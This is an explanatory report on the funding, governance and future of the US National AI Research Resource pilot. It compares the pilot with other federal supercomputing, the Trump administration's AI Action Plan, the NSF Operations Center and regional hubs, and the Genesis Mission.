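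The real pilot gets less computing than this from its $30 million because it must also pay for user support, training and coordination. But it also uses donated computing and university supercomputers that the NSF bought with other money. The figure is therefore useful for judging how much Congress has added, but not the value of everything researchers receive.

The NAIRR Task Force's plan would have cost about $430 million a year on average, or 14 times as much. At the same rental price, that would buy 172 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 19,600 GPUs all year, though the task force also wanted to spend some of the money on data, training and staff.

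Large technology companies spend far more. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. Some of that will go to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but at that rate the company spends $30 million in about 70 minutes. Even if Congress multiplied the pilot's budget by 14, it would still be far smaller than Amazon's planned spending.

### Public computing outside the NAIRR

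The full NAIRR can fairly be called stalled. Congress has never funded the task force's plan, and $30 million a year is not enough to carry it out. The pilot has not stalled, because it has kept its funding through a change of president and a long fight over the NSF's budget. Public computing in general has not stalled either, because the government has paid for much larger machines through other parts of the budget.

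The NSF's biggest computing project is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility at the University of Texas at Austin, which houses the Horizon supercomputer. The NSF began building the facility in 2024 at a cost of $457 million, about 15 times the pilot's annual funding. The money comes from the NSF's account for major equipment and construction, which also pays for work in Antarctica. That account received $251 million in FY2026 for all its projects.

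Horizon is funded through a separate construction account, which gives it a clearer claim on money than the pilot has, but its funding is still not secure. Congress provided $234 million for that account in FY2025 and labelled it emergency spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump disagreed with the label and cancelled the full amount. The NSF's FY2027 request still includes the Texas facility.

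The Department of Energy is building computers on a larger scale, with companies paying part of the cost. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, worth about $1 billion in public and private money, to build two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The same month it announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 NVIDIA chips that it is developing with NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Solstice would have about 73 times as many chips as the pilot's $30 million could rent in the example above.

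These machines serve different users. Horizon is meant mainly for scientific projects too large for ordinary university supercomputers, such as detailed simulations of storms or earthquakes. The Energy Department awards most of the time on its existing leading supercomputers through competitions. University researchers can enter without an Energy Department grant, but they usually have to show that their project needs a very large machine and that their software can use it well. Some of the new AI systems also come with obligations to the companies that helped pay for them. A department official told Reuters that the government and its partners would share the computing power under the AMD deal.

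The pilot has much lower requirements for newcomers, and it offers commercial AI models, which a supercomputer does not provide by itself. More money for Horizon or Solstice would therefore do little for a small college unless the machines' operators reserved some time for NAIRR users, as the Energy Department did with its Summit supercomputer when the pilot began.

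## How the Trump administration has treated the NAIRR

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the NSF to launch the NAIRR Pilot. His administration then continued the pilot, endorsed it in the administration's main AI strategy and gave it an operations center with funding for up to five years. The new NSF programs around the NAIRR pay mostly for staff, websites, data systems and training, and leave others to buy the computers.

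### Why the pilot outlived the order

When Trump revoked the order, the NSF had already been running the pilot for a year. An executive order is an instruction to agencies on how to use powers that Congress has given them, so revoking it leaves those powers in place. The NSF's founding law of 1950, as amended, lets it support the use of computers in research. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed it to fund AI research and education and to set up the NAIRR Task Force, as the House Science Committee (2026) noted in a hearing briefing paper. Neither law requires the NSF to run a NAIRR, so the agency could also have closed the pilot.

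Closing the pilot would have meant unwinding many separate arrangements. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), an NSF call for proposals, explains that the agency built the pilot on its existing investments in supercomputers, networks and user support. Separately funded teams run the website, outreach and allocations.

The pilot's future looked uncertain at first. On 23 January Trump told his advisers to identify actions taken under the old order that might "present obstacles to" his new AI policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* that the pilot would probably not close immediately but might stop taking new projects. But the pilot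 kept growing, and had approved 350 projects by April.

### Staff losses and cancelled grants

The NSF itself was in much more trouble. In February 2025 it dismissed about 170 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, including AI specialists, according to Nover's *Trump cuts come to the National Science Foundation*. Axios' *National Science Foundation is reinstating fired probationary employees* (2025) reported that the agency soon moved to reinstate 84 of them. Around 120 others took a government buyout, according to Zhang's *NSF Begins Reinstating Some Probationary Employees After Mass Layoffs* (2025). These figures suggest a net loss of about 200 people.

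On 18 April the NSF began cancelling grants it considered "not aligned with agency priorities". Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned six days later (Seger, *NSF Continues Grant Terminations; Director Resigns*, 2025). By late May the agency had cancelled over 1,700 grants, about 800 of them in science and technology education, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025).

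The cancelled grants included some for AI research. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for research on AI literacy more than a year early and received no official explanation. "This is the one that I thought was totally safe," she told The New York Times (Miller and Zimmer, 2025). Other cancelled grants covered deepfake detection, which was also a subject in the pilot's first round of projects.

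It is not known whether the cuts ended any NAIRR project. A researcher whose grant is cancelled keeps the computing allocation but may lose the money to pay the people who were going to use it. The pilot's published totals would not show whether this had ended a project, because they count allocations, not completed work.

### What the AI Action Plan recommends

The administration published its strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. (Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* misdates it to July 2026.) In the copy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the recommendations on the NAIRR come under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Open-weight models are ones whose developers let anyone download and modify them. The administration recommends that the government:

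- work with industry, through the NAIRR pilot and other agencies, to improve the financial market for compute
- partner with leading technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the pilot
- lay the groundwork for a "lean and sustainable" operation to run the NAIRR and bring its resources to more researchers and educators.

The first of these was a new idea for the NAIRR. Buying a large amount of computing often requires a long contract with a big cloud company, which few academics can afford. In a spot market, a university group could buy a few weeks of spare capacity at the current price. In a forward market, it could fix a price now for computing it needed next year. Either would help a group with a modest grant, but one with no money would still need an allocation.

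The government had not created such a market by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's 103 recommendations. NVIDIA and six financial institutions had signed preliminary agreements that month to create platforms for financing AI infrastructure. These platforms would mainly let investors put money into computing rather than sell short blocks of it to academics.

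The three recommendations include no funding amounts or deadlines, and no call for Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act. The plan also gave the NSF a lot of work while the administration wanted to cut the agency's budget by more than half. In *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, published by the Brookings Institution, Korpan accused the administration of "gutting the very agency it relies on". Congress has since rejected the largest cuts, but the NSF still has to take on this work after losing many of its staff.

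### How the stated purpose changed

Under Biden, the NSF launched the pilot with the slogan of democratizing AI research and gave its first computing awards to projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Trump administration presents the NAIRR mainly as a way to support open models, speed up scientific discovery and keep the United States ahead in AI.

Three of the programme's four formal goals have changed little since 2023. The NAIRR Task Force's plan that year aimed to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. In the NSF's 2025 call for proposals, the diversity goal has become one about expanding the AI workforce. Trustworthy AI has become "AI interpretability, security, and trust", so much of the safety research that the pilot supported in 2024 still fits. The NSF still justifies the programme on the grounds that some researchers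 lack access to the tools they need.

The Action Plan has a separate section on AI interpretability, control and robustness. It calls for a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with the NSF as a partner, but does not connect this work to the NAIRR. A university team studying how models reach their outputs could therefore get federal support for its research and still have to compete separately for computing.

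The administration has also supported open models outside the NAIRR. The NSF put $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million into a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science, according to an NSF newsletter. The NSF's share is two and a half times what Congress set aside for the whole NAIRR pilot in FY2026.

### The Operations Center

The NSF acted on the plan's third recommendation within six weeks, inviting proposals on 2 September 2025 for a NAIRR Operations Center. Proposals were due by 4 February 2026. On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced an award of $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego center, directs the Operations Center. Early versions of the CREATE AI Act would have required a similar competition to choose an operator, but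 the NSF could hold one without a new law.

The award averages $7 million a year. The task force had expected an operator to cost $55 million to $65 million a year, though for a much larger NAIRR. The NSF also pays the pilot's existing teams separately for now, so the $7 million is not the full cost of running the programme.

The center will coordinate the organisations that supply resources, build a single website for finding and requesting them, train users and collect data on results. It must set up a forum in which users elect their own chair and board. Under the NSF's call, the center may not use the award to carry out research projects, to buy or operate the computers that researchers use for their projects, or to run competitions that select and fund new resources.

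The last restriction also limits a conflict of interest. Both partners operate supercomputers that the pilot uses, and without the restriction they could choose their own machines. They could still favour those machines in smaller ways, such as in the website's recommendations to newcomers.

Applicants will probably notice little change at first. If the NSF counts from 1 September 2026, the center has until September 2027 to replace the pilot's website and propose how it would handle allocations and user support. The center must then phase in any change to those services over at least six months, so a new application process may not be fully in place until 2028. The NSF will review the center after 24 months, in about September 2028, and agree further milestones with it. The center could later apply for another five years.

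A good website could substantially help some researchers. Sandra Gesing complained in 2025 that many do not know which resource suits them, and the NSF wants the site to help with this. Better matching could also put idle capacity to use, since about a fifth of partner resources were unused in early 2025. But the center cannot add machines once the available ones are full. It also cannot pay a student's salary or make a company resume a paused donation.

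The center may also produce better evidence on whether the NAIRR works. The NSF suggests tracking patents, startups and the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR resources. These measures would be better than counting projects, although some of those papers would have appeared without the NAIRR. The call lets the NSF fund a separate evaluator but does not commit it to doing so.

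### Hubs, data systems and the Genesis Mission

In the summer of 2026 the administration announced several larger programmes linked to the NAIRR. They differ in who provides the computing and who can use it.

| Programme | What federal money pays for | Who provides the computing | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Operations Center | Coordination, website, training | Existing NAIRR partners | Anyone eligible for the NAIRR |
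| State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs | Specialist staff, training, courses | States, universities, companies and philanthropies | Researchers, teachers and students in each region |
| Integrated Data Systems and Services | Data platforms and tools | Mostly existing machines and clouds | Researchers across science and engineering |
| Genesis Mission | Research projects and a shared platform | Energy Department laboratories and industry partners | Federal agencies, funded projects and vetted outside partners |

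The NSF announced the hubs on 4 August 2026, with about $100 million in funding. It expects to make around 10 awards of $4 million to $12 million each, with no more than one per state or multi-state region. Universities and nonprofits can apply on behalf of a consortium. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) requires the consortium to find all the money for computing, data and software itself. The NSF will pay for staff to run the systems and help scientists use them.

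Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in the NSF announcement that regional partners would pool their resources and obtain more computing than any one of them, or any federal programme, could provide alone. His claim about federal programmes is hard to accept when the Energy Department is building a system as large as Solstice. The approach could still bring in money that the NSF does not have, and NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell say they intend to support participants.

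The hubs may help the regions that need them least. The NSF created the programme because access to AI computing is "highly uneven across the nation", but applicants must show that they already have the computing they need or are acquiring it. That is much easier for a state with a rich university and a willing governor than for a state without them. The NSF offers planning grants to regions that need more time, and it asks every hub to explain how it will serve smaller institutions and community colleges.

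The NSF expects hubs to share resources and experience with the NAIRR, and encourages them to lend spare capacity and borrow it when they are full. It does not require them to reserve time for NAIRR users elsewhere. A researcher in a state without a hub would therefore gain only if other regions chose to share. The first deadline passed on 4 November 2026, and the next is a year later.

The data systems awards, announced in July 2026, provide $83 million for six named projects and some planning grants. They are more directly linked to the NAIRR. The Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin is building a system to connect scientific data collections to computing resources, including the NAIRR, so that researchers can train models on large datasets more easily. Another project, at UCLA, will let researchers and students use NSF-supported supercomputers and commercial clouds through a web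 browser (NSF). These projects should save scientists time, but they rely largely on computers that other programmes have paid for.

The Genesis Mission is far larger than the NAIRR and has a different purpose. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to use AI to solve scientific problems in fields such as fusion energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The Energy Department is building a platform that combines its supercomputers with scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), does not mention the NAIRR and requires strict vetting of outside users.

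Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects that the Energy Department selected in its first round, according to *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026), a briefing from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. NSF's *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission* invites proposals that support the mission and says successful projects can apply for resources from both the NAIRR and the Genesis platform.

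UIDP goes further, suggesting that the NAIRR "increasingly appears to be used exclusively as a support resource" for the mission. That seems exaggerated. The NSF's letter allows Genesis projects to apply to the NAIRR but gives them no priority there, and the Operations Center's goals cover AI research and education in general. However, the center's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, has described it as specifically aligned with the mission (Bruch). If the NSF did start to favour Genesis projects, safety researchers would probably be among those to lose out, because the order's list of priority fields does not include the study of AI systems themselves.

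The mission could also compete with the NAIRR for money. The White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments in July 2026, but UIDP reported that Congress had appropriated only about $300 million specifically for the mission. Some congressional staff feared that agencies would take the rest from programmes that Congress had already funded. The pilot is not known to have lost money this way, but its $30 million has little legal protection.

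### Whether the NAIRR is now permanent

Government Executive describes the NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of the NSF, and there is a good case for this. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but it now has an operator with funding planned until about 2031, well into the next presidential term. A Republican administration has adopted a programme that began under a Democratic one, which should make it harder for either party to treat it as the other's project. The NSF also said in its FY2027 budget request that it wants to move the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage.

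The NSF's call for proposals is more cautious. It refers to a "potential transition to a long-term national capability" and makes continued funding depend on the center's performance, the NAIRR's priorities and the money available. A future director could legally let the agreement end.

The other reading is that the administration has kept a coordinating office without securing the computing it is meant to coordinate. The center and the hubs together account for about $135 million, four and a half times the pilot's FY2026 funding, but the NSF's rules prevent either from spending that money on the computing researchers need. The FY2027 request gives no figure for the NAIRR. Several companies' cloud offers were still paused in January 2026, six months after the administration called for more such partnerships.

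The ban on buying hardware does not in itself show neglect, because the task force also wanted an operator that did not run all of the machines. But the task force paired that operator with $750 million for new resources every two years. The administration has funded a small version of the operator and has proposed nothing comparable to the money for new resources. The NSF can still draw on computers that it pays for through other programmes, including Horizon in Texas. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas center, said the facility that houses Horizon would provide the computing that NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale", but he did not say how much of its computing time they would get.

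The NAIRR now has a fairly secure organisation, at least until 2028, but no secure supply of computing. This will matter more as its machines age. The task force assumed that each machine would last six years. Vista and DeltaAI, two of the pilot's main systems, entered service in 2024, so they would be due for replacement in about 2030, a year before the Operations Center's first award ends.
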